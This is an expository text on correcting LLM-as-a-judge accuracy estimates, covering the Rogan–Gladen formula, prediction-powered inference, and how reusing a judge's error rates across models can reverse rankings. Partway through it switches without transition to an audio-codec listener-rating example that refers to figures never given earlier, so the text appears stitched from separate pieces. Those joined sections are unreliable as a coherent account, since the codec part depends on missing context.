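A language-model judge that marks answers right or wrong makes two kinds of error, which can be corrected separately. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge accepts a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for $\theta$, following a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen for medical tests:

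$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 0.60, which the formula corrects to 0.50. The same judge would underrate a model with an accuracy above 0.75. Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ requires human labels, and in one example from Lee and colleagues, it took about 200 to get an interval narrower than 0.1.

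The Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with human-labelled samples in which 30% or 70% of answers were correct, compared with about 51% in the material under test. The paper's own method, which fits a curve from judge scores to human labels, was off by 0.14 in either direction. The Rogan–Gladen correction was off by less than 0.007 on average, but its confidence intervals were about nine times as wide.

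The intervals are wide because the correction divides by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small $J$ turns small errors in the estimates into large ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the tuned version of prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels.

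Fiedler shows that estimating a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%. The judge has $q_0 = q_1 = 0.65$ on A's answers and 0.70 on B's, so it accepts 59% of A's answers and 60% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 80% for A and 83% for B, which wrongly ranks B above A.

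Error rates do vary this much between models. Fiedler tested judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On mathematics, a judge built on Gemma 4 had a $J$ of 0.64 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.67 for answers from Qwen 2.5. On biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. A judge from another company, Mistral, had a similar gap on biology, so judges treating their own model family differently can't fully explain it. In one comparison on biology, reusing the error rates gave a confident answer in the wrong direction.

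In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference with fresh labels for each model stayed accurate when the judge's error rates differed between models. Reusing one set of error rates across models was sometimes worse than not correcting the judge at all. Fiedler recommends checking that $J$ is similar for both models before sharing a correction, but the check requires human labels for both, so sharing saves much less labeling.

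### Where the correction stops working

Listeners have to rate a random sample of the outputs being graded. Suppose the codec's 1,000 outputs are 80% speech, which listeners would rate 0.2 points below the metric's score, and 20% music, which they would rate 1.2 points below. The average gap is 0.4, as before. If listeners rate only speech, the corrected average is 3.7 instead of 3.5, and rating more speech only narrows the interval around the wrong number. An engineer who knows the proportions can sample speech and music separately and weight the two gaps by those proportions. Picking outputs because they sound odd or have low scores also biases the correction, and that bias is harder to undo.

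The corrected average of 3.5 also applies only to that panel and that set of competing codecs. The interval accounts for the choice of recordings but not of listeners. It also treats the recordings as independent, so it is too narrow if many come from the same few speakers.

Correcting the average barely improves single scores. In the example, the metric's typical error on one recording is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 0.89$$

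points, and subtracting 0.4 from every score reduces it only to 0.80. The order of the recordings doesn't change at all. Someone who wants to find the codec's worst outputs, or to choose the better of two versions of one recording, gets almost no help from the correction.

A correction also expires when the system changes. If the developers retrain the codec to raise the metric's score, its average might go from 3.9 to 4.2 while listeners' ratings stay at 3.5. Subtracting the old gap of 0.4 would then give 3.8 and suggest an improvement that nobody can hear. Only new ratings can reveal this, and small samples may miss it. With 50 ratings before the change and 50 after, the margin on the change in the gap is

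$$1.96 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} \approx 0.31$$

so a shift of 0.2 points would usually go undetected.
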